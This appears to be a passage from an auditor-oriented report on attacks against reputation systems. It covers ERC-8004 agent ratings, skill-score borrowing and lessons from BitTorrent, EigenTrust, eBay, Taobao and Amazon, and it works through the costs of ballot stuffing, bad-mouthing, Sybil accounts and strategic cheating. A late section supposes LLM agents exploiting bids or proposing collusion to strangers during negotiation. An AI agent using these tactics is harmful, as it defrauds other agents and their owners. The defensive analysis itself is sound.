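Suppose an agent has n ratings and an adversary adds one more, x. The new mean is (n × mean + x) / (n + 1). Setting this equal to the adversary's target and solving for x gives the rating it needs:

x = (n + 1) × target − n × mean

If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80, one more rating of 190 raises its mean to 90. The registry accepts values from about −10^38 to 10^38, a far wider range than an attack would need. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that mean to zero.

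Capping the values prevents this, but the adversary can still post many top ratings. After k ratings at the maximum, the mean is (n × mean + k × maximum) / (n + k). Setting this equal to the target gives:

k = n(target − mean) / (maximum − target)

With n = 10, a mean of 80, a target of 90 and a maximum of 100, k is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, so the adversary needs one top rating for each honest rating. Higher targets need more top ratings, with 30 to reach 95 and 190 to reach 99. A fractional result has to be rounded up.

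The matching formula for bad-mouthing is k = n(mean − target) / (target − minimum). Suppose a competitor has ten ratings averaging 90, and an adversary wants to lower that average to 80 on a scale that starts at 0. Then k is 10 × 10 / 80 = 1.25, so two ratings of zero are enough, compared with the ten false ratings it took to raise a score from 80 to 90. When most scores are near the top of the scale, a zero is much further from the mean than a 100 is, so a false complaint moves the mean more than false praise does. An auditor who calculates only how many false ratings it takes to inflate a score will miss the attack that needs fewer.

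The researchers applied the capped formula to tags that appear to use a 0–100 scale. On every chain, the median agent needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Most agents have very few ratings to outweigh, with an average of 2.0 per rated agent on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain.

### Whether each rating comes from a real transaction

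Almost no ratings in the registry cite evidence of a transaction. On Ethereum, 98.7% of ratings mention neither a payment nor a specific task, compared with 99.3% on Base and, after rounding, 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

Some reviewers may have paid without saying so, so the researchers searched for transfers by reviewers on Base of the kind used by x402, a payment protocol for software agents. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made one, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The search counted payments to anybody, but it missed customers who used a free service, paid by other means or paid from a different account. Most ratings therefore have no traceable x402 payment behind them, but this doesn't show that most are false.

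Ratings that do cite a payment are not much safer, because the registry never checks the citation. A reviewer can copy the reference for someone else's payment from the public ledger.

### What an attack costs and what it can take

The table gives the study's main results for each chain. The last three rows concern suspected Sybil reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
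| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings citing no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Median payments received by a paid agent | not measured | not measured | $0.70 |
| Reviewers under suspicion | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

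The ten top ratings in the worked example would cost 55 cents on Ethereum, about 4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and about 3 cents on Base. The adversary can post all ten from one account.

The median value at stake, $0.70, covers only agents on Base that had received at least one payment the researchers could trace to them. Most registered agents had no recorded payments, so attacking a typical one would gain nothing. For agents that do earn money, the figure is probably too low, because the researchers discarded payments to accounts shared by several agents and could not count money that passed through escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the work is done. The mean is much higher, at $16.74, so a few agents earn much more than the rest and are the likely targets. The study did not measure value at stake on the other two chains or try to establish whether manipulated scores had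 caused anyone a loss.

### Testing the Sybil figures for false positives

The researchers counted suspected Sybils by tracing how reviewers' accounts were funded. Every account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. For each reviewer, the researchers identified the account that first supplied this currency, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source and treated them as suspected Sybils.

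Unrelated people can share a funding source, because many users get their first currency by withdrawing it from an exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of customers from one account. The study excludes smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funding sources, but it doesn't mention excluding exchanges and reports no false-positive rate. An auditor can estimate that rate by running the same trace on accounts known to belong to different people. If 200 of 1,000 reviewers are fake, and the method flags all of them along with 60% of the 800 honest reviewers, it flags 680 reviewers (68%), and 71% of those are honest. A high percentage of flagged accounts is therefore weak evidence of fraud until the auditor knows how often the method flags honest reviewers.

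The study's own data allow a partial test. On Base, 770 ratings cite a payment, and the method flagged the reviewers behind 713 of them. The researchers traced 669 of the 770 citations to actual payments, so at least 612 ratings came from flagged reviewers and cited real payments. Either the reviewers copied other people's payment references, the operators paid themselves, or the reviewers were genuine customers who happened to share a funding source, and the method cannot distinguish these cases.

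How accounts behave is better evidence. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. Of the 80, 79 never made another transaction, a pattern that is hard to explain innocently. The tracing method does not count contracts as funding sources, so it can miss groups as obvious as this one. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts funded from a common source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total.

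Coordinated ratings can lower scores as well as raise them. When the researchers removed all suspect ratings and recalculated the scores of agents that still had other ratings, the median score fell 11 points on Ethereum and rose 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. The rise could mean bad-mouthing or just an automated reviewer that marks harshly. The 90.6% for Base is best read as the share of reviewers with a common funding source. It supports a finding of widespread coordination, but it is not an estimate of how many reviewers are fake.

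### The designers' reply

The registry's designers never meant the raw average to be a trust signal. In the first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected scoring to happen mostly outside the blockchain, in specialised services. Ethereum's later draft warns that summaries that don't filter reviewers are open to Sybil attacks. The deployed version's summary function runs only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers.

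*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* accepts that this was the design but notes that the expected services for rating reviewers do not yet exist. Callers can also meet the requirement to supply a list of reviewers without filtering anyone, because they can get the names of everyone who has rated an agent from the registry and submit them all. The designers' reply shows that the registry made no false promise, but it also means that the auditor needs to examine whichever marketplace or agent uses the records to make decisions. The auditor should ask that party which reviewers it trusts, how it chose them, and how many agents still have a score once it ignores everyone else.

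### Cheating on a schedule

All the attacks so far use false ratings. An adversary can also earn an honest record and then exploit it. Suppose a marketplace updates each seller's score after every trade with the rule

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome

where the outcome is 1 for an honest trade and 0 for a cheat. A seller that cheats on every tenth trade soon settles into a cycle. Its score is about 0.94 just before each cheat, drops to 0.9 × 0.94 ≈ 0.85, and climbs back to 0.94 over the next nine honest trades. It can continue like this for ever. If buyers require a score of 0.8, they will never refuse it.

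The seller's profit depends on which trade it cheats on. If it delivers on nine $1 sales but not on a tenth worth $1,000, 90% of its trades are honest, but those trades account for less than 1% of the money it received. Its score is the same as if all ten trades were worth $1.

Raising the requirement to 0.9 would shut the seller out after each cheat until it completed five more trades, which it could make with less demanding buyers or its own fake accounts. The stricter rule would also hurt honest sellers. One whose deliveries fail at random 10% of the time has an average score of 0.9, so its score would often fall below the requirement. Random failures spread evenly over small orders can produce the same score as theft concentrated on large ones.

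Prost calls this tactic strategic oscillation and notes that TrustGuard, a reputation system for peer-to-peer networks, was designed partly to counter it. An auditor's simplest test is to simulate a seller that behaves well on small trades and cheats on large ones, then compare its earnings with an honest seller's.

### Reputation carried from easy tasks to valuable ones

Agents are often good at some tasks and poor at others, so a platform may keep a separate score for each skill. It then faces a shortage of evidence, because an agent may have attempted a particular kind of task only once or never. A common remedy is to borrow evidence from related skills at a reduced weight. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, show how an adversary can exploit this. With a borrowing weight w, an agent's score on a skill is:

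(successes on the skill + w × successes on related skills) / (attempts at the skill + w × attempts at related skills)

With a weight of w = 0.1, an honest agent that has succeeded at 20 of 24 telephone tasks and 20 of 24 note-taking tasks scores (20 + 2) / (24 + 2.4), or about 0.83, for telephone tasks. An adversary that has completed one easy note-taking task and never attempted a telephone task scores (0 + 0.1) / (0 + 0.1) = 1. The weight cancels out of the adversary's score, so reducing it makes no difference. Limiting how many easy tasks an agent can count doesn't help either, because one is enough.

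Xia and Wang calculated the effect using the published results of 14 agents in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps for payments, messages, notes and similar tasks. Without an attacker, choosing the best agent for each skill raised the average score to 0.784, from 0.743 with one agent for everything. They then added an attacker with a perfect note-taking record and no ability at telephone tasks, and the system sent it the telephone tasks. Routing regret, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one chosen, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents used models from around 2024, but the weakness is in the formula and does not depend on the model.

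The attacker in this case did succeed at note-taking, and software checked the result, so verifying every transaction would not have stopped it. Learning from data which skills go together doesn't help either, because ability at note-taking and ability at telephone tasks were closely related among the honest agents, with a correlation of 0.86. A system that learns from those agents will treat success at one skill as evidence of ability at the other.

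The only defence that worked was refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct record in the skill, which reduced the attacker's regret to zero. But the attacker can get past this rule by failing one telephone task, which gives it a direct record. It then needs 64 successful easy tasks to outweigh the failure, for a score of 6.4 / 7.4, or about 0.86. With two failures, it did not succeed within the 64 easy tasks that the experiment allowed, but by the same formula 128 would give it the same score. The rule therefore raises the cost of a nearly free attack, and the auditor has to compare that cost with the value of the tasks the attack unlocks. If easy tasks cost a cent each, 128 of them cost $1.28. Requiring ten direct successes before borrowing begins would be safer but would also remove most of the benefit of borrowing.

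### The new attack that each remedy invites

A single extreme rating barely moves the median, but outnumbering the honest reviewers can be cheap. An agent on Base has about four ratings on average, and adding five more costs 1.4 cents. The median also hides occasional cheating completely, since a seller that cheats on four trades in ten has a median outcome of 1, the same as a seller that never cheats. The median is therefore reasonable for combining different people's opinions of the same conduct, but poor for summarising a seller's conduct over time.

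If each outcome is weighted by the value of the trade, the score of the seller that delivered nine $1 orders and stole $1,000 falls to 9 / 1,009, or about 0.01. The seller can get back to 0.9 by trading with itself. It needs $8,991 of apparently honest sales, which it can produce by moving the same money between its own accounts. If the marketplace takes 2% of each sale, this costs about $180, and the seller still gains $820 from the theft. The commission would have to exceed 11% to remove the gain. Flow-based ratings avoid the problem by counting only money that reaches providers the buyer already uses, and *AgentValve* applies the same idea to the amount that a buyer may safely pay.

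Requiring proof of payment hinders bad-mouthing a competitor more than ballot stuffing for one's own agent, though not by much where a typical purchase costs one cent. An adversary that praises its own agent pays itself and loses only the fees, while one that complains about a competitor has to buy something from that competitor and loses the money unless it gets a refund. The requirement can also exclude honest customers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* suggests checking that the payment went to the rated agent's registered account. But 668 of the 669 cited payments that the researchers traced on Base went to a single escrow account, so a strict version of this check would reject nearly all of them. Before the check could accept escrow payments, the platform running the escrow would have to publish which agent each payment was for.

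Faster forgetting gives more weight to recent conduct, so the score of a seller that turns dishonest falls sooner. The table compares three weights on the latest outcome, assuming buyers require a score of 0.8.

| Weight of the latest outcome | A perfect score after one cheat or one false complaint | Cheats in a row before a perfect score falls below 0.8 | Good trades needed to climb from 0 to 0.8 |
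|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 23 | 161 |

With a weight of 0.5, the seller can cheat only once before buyers turn away, but they return after two good trades. A single false complaint also shuts out an honest competitor. With a weight of 0.01, false complaints have little effect, but an established seller can cheat 23 times in a row, and an honest newcomer starting from zero needs 161 trades to qualify. No single weight handles cheating, false complaints and newcomers well. A platform could let the score fall quickly and recover slowly, which would deter scheduled cheating but also make each false complaint do longer damage. This makes sense only where complaints are hard to fake.

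Adversaries can also use penalties against other agents. QuickNode lowers an agent's reliability score when reviewers withdraw many of their ratings, so a competitor could post favourable ratings of the agent and then withdraw them, paying two small fees each time. Old accounts would work better than new ones for this, because QuickNode gives less weight to accounts with little history.

A system can instead calculate several scores and use the lowest, so that an adversary has to raise all of them. In simulations on artificial data, Prost found that under this rule networks of fake identities and groups of colluding accounts lost rank once they manipulated the scores more than slightly. The rule also weakened the link between rank and quality among honest accounts. Using the lowest score also makes it easier for a rival to lower an account's rank, because the rival needs to damage only one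 score.

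## Learning from attacks on peer-to-peer networks

ERC-8004's ratings go back less than a year, too short a time to show how users and designers respond once attacks become known. File-sharing networks have a record of more than twenty years. Their users download files from one another's computers instead of from a central server, so the networks work only if people also upload. Each user runs a client, a program that, like an AI agent in an open market, trades with strangers' programs and decides whom to serve without consulting its owner. In both settings, no central authority enforces the rules, and anyone can install software that somebody has rewritten.

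The temptation to cheat is similar too. Uploading takes up part of a user's connection and brings no benefit by itself. *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit* cites a study of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, in which 85% of users shared no files. Later networks tried to reward uploading, and each needed a rule for deciding who had earned the reward.

### KaZaA and self-reported contributions

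KaZaA, a network popular in the early 2000s, gave download priority to users who had shared more. Each client calculated its own user's contribution and reported it to other clients. Modified clients reported the maximum, whatever their users had shared. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues write in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* that this early remedy for free-riding failed because users could fake their priority.

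The attack takes its users almost no effort, since one programmer can write the modified client for everybody. It can also leave honest users worse off than if there were no reward. Suppose ten users want the same file and nine falsely report the maximum contribution. The tenth, who reports a real but moderate contribution, goes to the back of the queue, but would on average have been in the middle if the queue had no priorities.

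### How BitTorrent decides whom to serve

BitTorrent rewards only what each client can measure for itself. It splits a file into pieces, and the clients downloading the file, called a swarm, trade the pieces they have for the ones they lack. A coordinating server, the tracker, gives each newcomer a random list of other members, usually about 50. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes how the client he designed chooses whom to upload to:

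1. It measures how fast each of the others has been sending it data, averaged over about 20 seconds.
2. Every ten seconds, it picks the fastest senders and uploads to them. It refuses to upload to the rest, which is called choking.
3. It also uploads to one other client, whatever that client has sent, and changes this choice every 30 seconds. This is called an optimistic unchoke.
4. When its own download is complete, it has no incoming data to compare. If its user leaves it running, it becomes a seeder, which uploads and gets nothing back.

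A client typically has four upload slots and divides its capacity equally among them. It gives three slots to clients that have earned them and the fourth to an unfamiliar client that hasn't had to earn it.

Reciprocity cannot work without a gift of this kind. Newcomers have no pieces to trade, and if every client waited to receive data before sending any, no trading would start. Cohen compares the optimistic unchoke to cooperating in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The unchoke also helps clients find better trading partners. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, in *BitTorrent is an Auction*, report that when other researchers replaced the optimistic unchoke with a stricter rule, free-riders suffered more but the average download took longer.

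### Living on gifts to strangers

Each giver gives little, but one client can collect gifts from many givers. Suppose every client in a large swarm uploads at 40 KB/s and has 50 connections. Each gift slot provides 10 KB/s, and a client with 50 connections can expect to occupy about one at any time. A client that connects to 250 others and uploads nothing can expect about five slots, or 50 KB/s, which is more than the 40 KB/s that ordinary clients average by trading.

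In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, Locher, Moore and colleagues (2006) built BitThief, a client that exploited this weakness. It downloaded entire files without contributing any real data, even from swarms without seeders. The research literature calls its users free-riders, but they would count as adversaries in this report because the client is designed to get around the rule peers use to choose whom to serve.

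Sirivianos and colleagues tested the same idea, which they called the large-view exploit, by changing an existing client as little as possible. Their version asked the tracker for more peers every 15 seconds, connected to every peer it learned of and never uploaded. They ran it beside an ordinary client once in each of 15 public swarms, and it finished first in 12. The other three swarms were so small that the ordinary client's list already covered most of the members.

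They then built private swarms of about 300 clients on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, and varied the share of clients that used the exploit. The table gives the average time to download a 12 MB file.

| Share of clients using the exploit | Their download time | Ordinary clients' download time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 seconds |
| 10% | 823 seconds | 872 seconds |
| 40% | 1,299 seconds | 1,290 seconds |
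| 60% | 1,720 seconds | 1,581 seconds |

When 10% of clients cheat, the cheats finish sooner than the ordinary clients, but both groups are slower than they would be if nobody cheated, which makes the swarm a social dilemma. The cheats' advantage disappears when about 40% of clients cheat, because gifts run out. If 60% of 300 clients cheat, the 120 ordinary clients have about 120 gift slots, or at most two-thirds of a slot for each cheat. Users who cared only about speed would have little reason to start cheating once 40% of clients were doing it, but by then everybody's download would take about 75% longer. Users who also wanted to save their upload capacity would continue to switch to cheating.

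The researchers also tried a refinement of the attack that backfired. Some clients favoured peers they had not served recently, so the researchers had their cheats disconnect and reconnect to erase their history, a form of whitewashing. When 10% of clients were cheats, this lengthened the cheats' average download from 823 to 852 seconds. The researchers think the reconnections kept ordinary clients from finding good partners, which slowed the whole swarm. An auditor should therefore test an attack before assuming that it benefits the attacker.

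Sirivianos and colleagues propose a defence in which a public formula determines which clients may connect to one another, so anyone can recognise and refuse a client that contacts too many others. This requires the tracker to send every member the complete, current membership list, which adds to its load.

*Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* (Nielson, Spare and Wallach, 2011) instead gives clients lasting identities, so that seeders can reserve capacity for clients that seeded to them before. In simulations, rewarded clients' download times improved by up to 50% compared with those of unrewarded clients. A client gains nothing by returning under a new name, because the new name has no credit. But clients benefit only if they meet again, and honest newcomers get less of the seeders' capacity.

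### Paying the minimum

Piatek and colleagues built BitTyrant, a client that exploits the earned slots as well as the gifts. Suppose a client offers three earned slots of 10 KB/s each, and four others send it 12, 9, 5 and 3 KB/s. The top three get 10 each. The one sending 12 could cut its rate to just over 3 and still get 10, because all three slots provide the same rate. It could also split its 12 between two identities that send 6 each, which would take two of the three slots and get 20 in total.

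Levin and colleagues argue that this makes BitTorrent an auction, although most researchers had described it as tit-for-tat, the strategy of repeating the other side's last move. Tit-for-tat gives a partner no reason to cooperate less than fully, whereas the best bid in BitTorrent's auction is the lowest one that still wins.

BitTyrant finds that bid by trial and error. For each peer, it estimates the upload rate needed to win a slot and the download rate it would get in return. It ranks peers by download per unit of upload and serves them in that order until its upload capacity runs out. If a peer keeps reciprocating for three rounds, BitTyrant cuts its upload rate to that peer by 10%. If the peer stops reciprocating, BitTyrant raises its estimate of the necessary rate by 20%.

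Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and Azureus, then the most popular BitTorrent client, in 114 public swarms with the same upload limit. BitTyrant downloaded 1.72 times as fast as Azureus in the median swarm and at least twice as fast in a quarter of them.

BitTyrant's effect on others depends on what its users do with the capacity they save. In a test with 350 PlanetLab machines, downloads became faster when everyone used BitTyrant and still contributed all their capacity. When the fastest machines instead withheld any capacity that no longer improved their own downloads, the average download time for a slow machine rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Slow machines had depended on fast ones giving away much more than they needed to.

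Levin and colleagues propose dividing upload capacity among peers in proportion to what each one sends. In the example, the four peers send 29 KB/s in total, so the one sending 12 KB/s would get 12/29 of the available 30 KB/s, or about 12.4 KB/s. Cutting its rate to 3.1 KB/s would reduce its share to about 4.6 KB/s, and splitting into two identities would not change its total share. They prove that, within their model, no client gains by departing from this rule. However, a newcomer with nothing to send gets nothing, so they had to design a separate procedure for newcomers.

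### EigenTrust and the need for a trusted starting point

Direct reciprocity does not help a client judge a peer it has never dealt with. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addresses this by combining everyone's experience into one score per peer, with the aim of stopping the spread of fake and infected files. Each peer's score is calculated and stored by other peers, whereas in KaZaA each peer reported its own.

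Each peer first subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, counts negative results as zero, and divides by the total. If peer i has a net count s(i, j) for peer j, its normalised trust in j is

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / sum over all k of max(s(i, k), 0)

A peer with eight good downloads from B and two from C gives B a score of 0.8 and C a score of 0.2. Since the scores each peer gives must add up to 1, a liar cannot overwhelm the system by claiming a million good downloads from a friend. But the division discards information, because 800 and 200 good downloads produce the same scores as eight and two. A peer that has cheated and a peer that nobody has tried both get zero.

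The scores then spread through the network. In each round, a peer's new score is the sum of the trust others place in it, weighted by their own scores:

new t(j) = sum over all i of c(i, j) × t(i)

Repeating this until the scores settle gives more weight to the opinions of trusted peers. A group of colluders that trust only each other can exploit this. Suppose honest peers give 5% of their trust to such a group, perhaps because it shares a few good files. In every round, 5% of the honest peers' total score flows into the group and none flows out. If the honest peers start with all of the score, they hold less than half of it after 14 rounds and eventually almost none.

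EigenTrust prevents this by returning a fixed fraction of all trust in each round to pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. If that fraction is 0.2 and the pre-trusted peers are all honest, the colluders' share m settles at about 17%, the solution to m = 0.8 × (m + 0.05 × (1 − m)). If colluders hold one tenth of the pre-trusted peers' weight, their share rises to 25%. The auditor therefore needs to know who chose the pre-trusted peers and whether an adversary could become one.

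In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files people downloaded, even when malicious peers cooperated to defeat it. Colluders did more damage when they disguised themselves by also serving genuine files, because those files earned them trust from honest peers. Under the formula, if they receive 20% of honest peers' trust instead of 5%, their share of all trust rises from 17% to 44%. But the disguise requires them to supply useful files. As Prost notes, EigenTrust still isn't Sybil-proof, although the pre-trusted peers limit the damage.

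### Collusion among real users in Maze

Maze, a Chinese file-sharing network with more than 1.4 million registered users, provided evidence of how colluders behave in practice, rather than how researchers expect them to behave in simulations. The academic team that ran it could examine complete records of who sent what to whom. Users earned points by uploading files and spent them on downloads.

*An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Yang and Zhang) found that the points generally worked but also encouraged the more selfish users to whitewash their accounts. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) searched the logs for groups of users who generated points together, using detectors for signs such as repeated transfers of the same content and pairs of users who traded mostly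 with each other. The patterns it found resembled those of web spam, in which groups of pages link to one another to rise in search results.

Maze's points were easy to farm because an upload earned more points than the matching download deducted. Suppose an upload earns 1.5 points per megabyte and a download deducts 1. If two accounts send each other 100 MB, each earns 150 points and loses 100, for a net gain of 50. They can repeat this with the same file as often as they like, and the transfers take almost no resources if both accounts are on one machine.

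The auditor can check for this weakness by adding up what all parties to a transaction gain and lose under the rules. If the total is positive, accomplices can profit from fake transactions. Making the total zero removes that profit, but if new accounts start with free points, an adversary can still open accounts and spend their points on downloads from its main account. Detecting collusion is a weaker defence than fixing the rule, because friends who mostly share with each other can look like colluders in the logs.

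### Which exploits spread, and why BitTorrent survived

Ordinary users cheated in KaZaA and Maze. BitThief and the large-view exploit began as research demonstrations, and there is little evidence that many people adopted them. *Building BitTyrant, a (more) strategic BitTorrent client* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) reports that people had downloaded BitTyrant hundreds of thousands of times by August 2007. But the released version always contributed its spare capacity, according to the University of Washington's *BitTyrant* page, so it was not the selfish version that had slowed everyone down in the tests. The developers released their last version in September 2007.

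Free-riding continued in a milder form. *Sharing Incentives for Lazy Free-Riders in BitTorrent and the BarterCast Reputation System* (Ganga, 2010) reports that die-hard free-riders, who try to avoid uploading altogether, were uncommon, while lazy ones, who stop sharing once they have their file, were common. *Credit Mining* (Zhang, 2018) still described free-riding as a critical problem for BitTorrent's speed and file availability.

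Piatek and colleagues attribute BitTorrent's survival to most people using the software as it came and not trying to cheat. They found that a minority of generous users with fast connections improved performance more than the reciprocity rule did. They also describe an explanation they attribute to Hales and Patarin, that swarms with many generous members last while selfish ones die out. In both explanations, BitTorrent's success depends more on users' behaviour than on the mechanism, so it is weak evidence that the rules would withstand a population of determined adversaries.

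Developers also repaired some faults quickly. In 2014, researchers showed that a few malicious clients could take up seeders' bandwidth and greatly slow a swarm. According to TorrentFreak's *Attackers Can ‘Steal’ Bandwidth From BitTorrent Seeders, Research Finds*, some popular clients were already immune. Vuze was partly vulnerable, but its developers soon patched it. Because people used several independent clients, the flaw did not expose everyone.

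### Questions to ask about an agent mechanism

An auditor can start by listing every input to the mechanism and noting who measures it. Even BitTorrent relies on clients to report which pieces they have. Levin and colleagues found that a client that under-reports its pieces can keep other clients interested for longer and speed up its own download. Early seeders favoured the fastest downloaders, so a client could look faster and attract seeders by announcing pieces it didn't have. Later versions chose which clients to upload to at random. In an agent marketplace, the self-reported inputs might include an agent's earnings, its spare capacity or the model it runs on. The auditor should calculate what an agent would gain by reporting the highest value, the lowest value or nothing at all for each input.

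The auditor should also multiply the value a stranger can get before contributing anything by the number of providers one adversary can reach. A free trial worth 10 cents is a negligible risk to each seller, but a buyer who takes one from each of 5,000 sellers collects $500 worth of service. The sellers therefore need a shared record of trials as well as costly identities.

Finally, the auditor needs to know who can run a modified client. If anyone can, participants can ignore every rule that exists only in their own software, and tests with the official version reveal little about security. A better test is to replace 10%, 40% and 60% of the agents with cheating versions, as in the PlanetLab experiments, and record what both groups earn. The results show how common cheating must become before it stops being worthwhile, and how much everyone has lost by then.

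### Where AI agents differ from file-sharing clients

The inertia that protected BitTorrent is likely to be weaker among AI agents. To exploit BitTorrent, a programmer had to understand its rules and write a modified client, which other users then had to find and install. The owner of an LLM agent can change its behaviour with a one-sentence instruction. An agent told to spend as little as possible might find the lowest winning bid by itself, as BitTyrant did with a fixed rule, even if its owner didn't intend to cheat. Honest agents can also adapt, but an adversary may be able to exploit the way they learn.

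An agent that steals money also has a reason to keep stealing, because it can always use more. A BitTorrent user usually wants only one copy of a file, so someone who downloads it without uploading has little reason to download it again.

Payment removes some of the need for gifts, because a newcomer with nothing to trade can buy what it needs. But either the buyer has to pay first or the seller has to deliver first, and whoever goes first risks getting nothing in return. BitTorrent kept this risk small by trading in small pieces that the receiver could check. Agents can do the same by splitting a $100 job into 100 stages of $1, if each stage is useful and checkable by itself. This works better for translating a long document than for finding a single fault in a program, where all the value may arrive at the last step.

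Adversaries can also exploit negotiation. A BitTorrent client responds only to the data it receives, but an LLM agent can read a message from a partner that has failed to deliver, accept its explanation and give it another chance. Agents can also propose collusion to strangers during ordinary bargaining. An audit that tests only the payment and scoring rules would miss both attacks, so the adversaries used in testing need to be able to send messages.

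## Learning from attacks on online marketplaces

A seller who games a marketplace's ratings makes money and can pay others to help, so marketplaces have the longest record of paid attacks on reputation. Cheating on a file-sharing network, by comparison, saves only some upload capacity. Much of the false feedback on marketplaces followed sales that the marketplace itself had recorded, so checking that every rating came from a transaction would not have caught it.

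### Ratings given under threat

On eBay, buyers and sellers originally rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared as soon as someone posted it. A seller could wait for the buyer to go first and then retaliate against a negative rating by leaving one in return. Buyers who warned strangers about a bad seller therefore gained little and put their own records at risk.

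Retaliation can hide a bad seller without any false praise. Suppose a seller fails on 10 of every 100 sales. All 90 satisfied buyers leave a positive rating, but fear of retaliation keeps three quarters of the other 10 silent. The seller then gets 2.5 complaints on average, and 97.3% of its ratings are positive. A seller that fails on 2 of every 100 sales gets 99.5% if the same share of its dissatisfied buyers stay silent. The gap of 8 percentage points in their success rates shrinks to about 2 in their ratings.

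*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) studied how buyers and sellers reciprocate each other's ratings on eBay and other platforms, then tested remedies in laboratory markets. One remedy hid both ratings until both sides had rated or the rating period had ended. Another kept the two-way ratings but added a detailed score that only buyers could give. The study found that changing how feedback flows can make reputations more accurate and increase both trust and efficient trade. eBay introduced one-sided detailed ratings in 2007 and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings a year later.

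Hiding the ratings does not remove the threat completely, because a seller that has cheated can guess that a complaint is coming and complain first. Letting traders withdraw ratings can also backfire. In later experiments, *Dispute resolution or escalation?* (2018), Bolton and colleagues found that when both sides could agree to withdraw their ratings, traders left negative ones whatever the other side had done, to have something to bargain with.

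### Ratings traded for pennies

*Reputation in Online Auctions* (Brown and Morgan, 2006) describes eBay sellers who offered almost worthless items, such as a riddle for one cent, and made it clear that buyers were really paying for a positive rating. The buyer and seller rated each other positively, and both scores rose. In eBay's main score, a one-cent sale counted as much as an expensive one.

If a listing costs 25 cents and the riddle sells for one cent, the seller pays 24 cents for each rating. A hundred ratings cost $24, and the seller can then offer a $1,000 camera with a record of a hundred satisfied customers. The payments are real, and the buyers are real people who don't know one another, so a search for Sybil accounts finds nothing.

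Showing the value of past sales exposes this version of the attack. But two strangers can get around this by buying $100 gift cards from each other, paying only the marketplace's commission. The auditor should therefore check both the price of each past sale and what it cost the seller after fees and returned favours.

### Staged sales on Taobao

On Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, sellers could hire a service to fake orders and ratings. A seller posted a task, and a worker placed an order, received the money back, confirmed a fake delivery and left a good rating. Xu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, infiltrated five of these services and collected data from them daily for two months.

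The study found more than 11,000 sellers posting at least 219,165 fake-order tasks, or about 20 each. The goods in these orders were priced at over $3.4 million in total, but the services earned only about $46,000, or 21 cents per task. Sellers who used the services built their reputations at least ten times as fast as honest sellers.

Taobao detected and penalised only 2.2% of these sellers. At that rate, only a penalty of more than about $4,500 will deter a seller that expects to gain $100 from a better score. A seller that can abandon its shop and open another will never pay that much. The true detection rate may be higher, since Taobao could have caught some sellers after the two months ended, but even at twice the rate, the penalty would have to be over $2,000.

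### Bought reviews on Amazon

Amazon marks reviews from people who bought the product through its site, so sellers who want fake reviews recruit real customers. In private Facebook groups, they ask members to buy a product and leave a five-star review, and they then refund the price. Some add a commission of a few dollars. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected these requests by hand, then tracked the products' ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices on Amazon. They could therefore identify manipulated products from the requests instead of guessing from the wording of reviews.

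A seller who buys a review by refunding the reviewer's purchase loses less than the amount refunded. Suppose a product sells for $25, costs $8 to make and deliver, and carries a 15% Amazon fee of $3.75. The seller receives $21.25 from the sale and refunds $25, so the review costs $3.75 plus the $8 product, or $11.75. A genuine sale earns $13.25, so one extra sale pays for the review, or two if the reviewer also gets a $6 commission.

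He and colleagues found that sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had plenty of reviews and high ratings. Ratings and review numbers rose significantly, but only for a short time, and sales ranks also improved. Sellers might have bought reviews while also advertising more, which would make the reviews look more effective than they were. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy and found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

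When sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products. This counts against a possible defence of buying reviews, which is that it works like advertising and helps good new products get noticed. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews of the products in the study, but the average delay was more than 100 days, and by then the sellers had already made the extra sales.

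### False complaints about rival hotels

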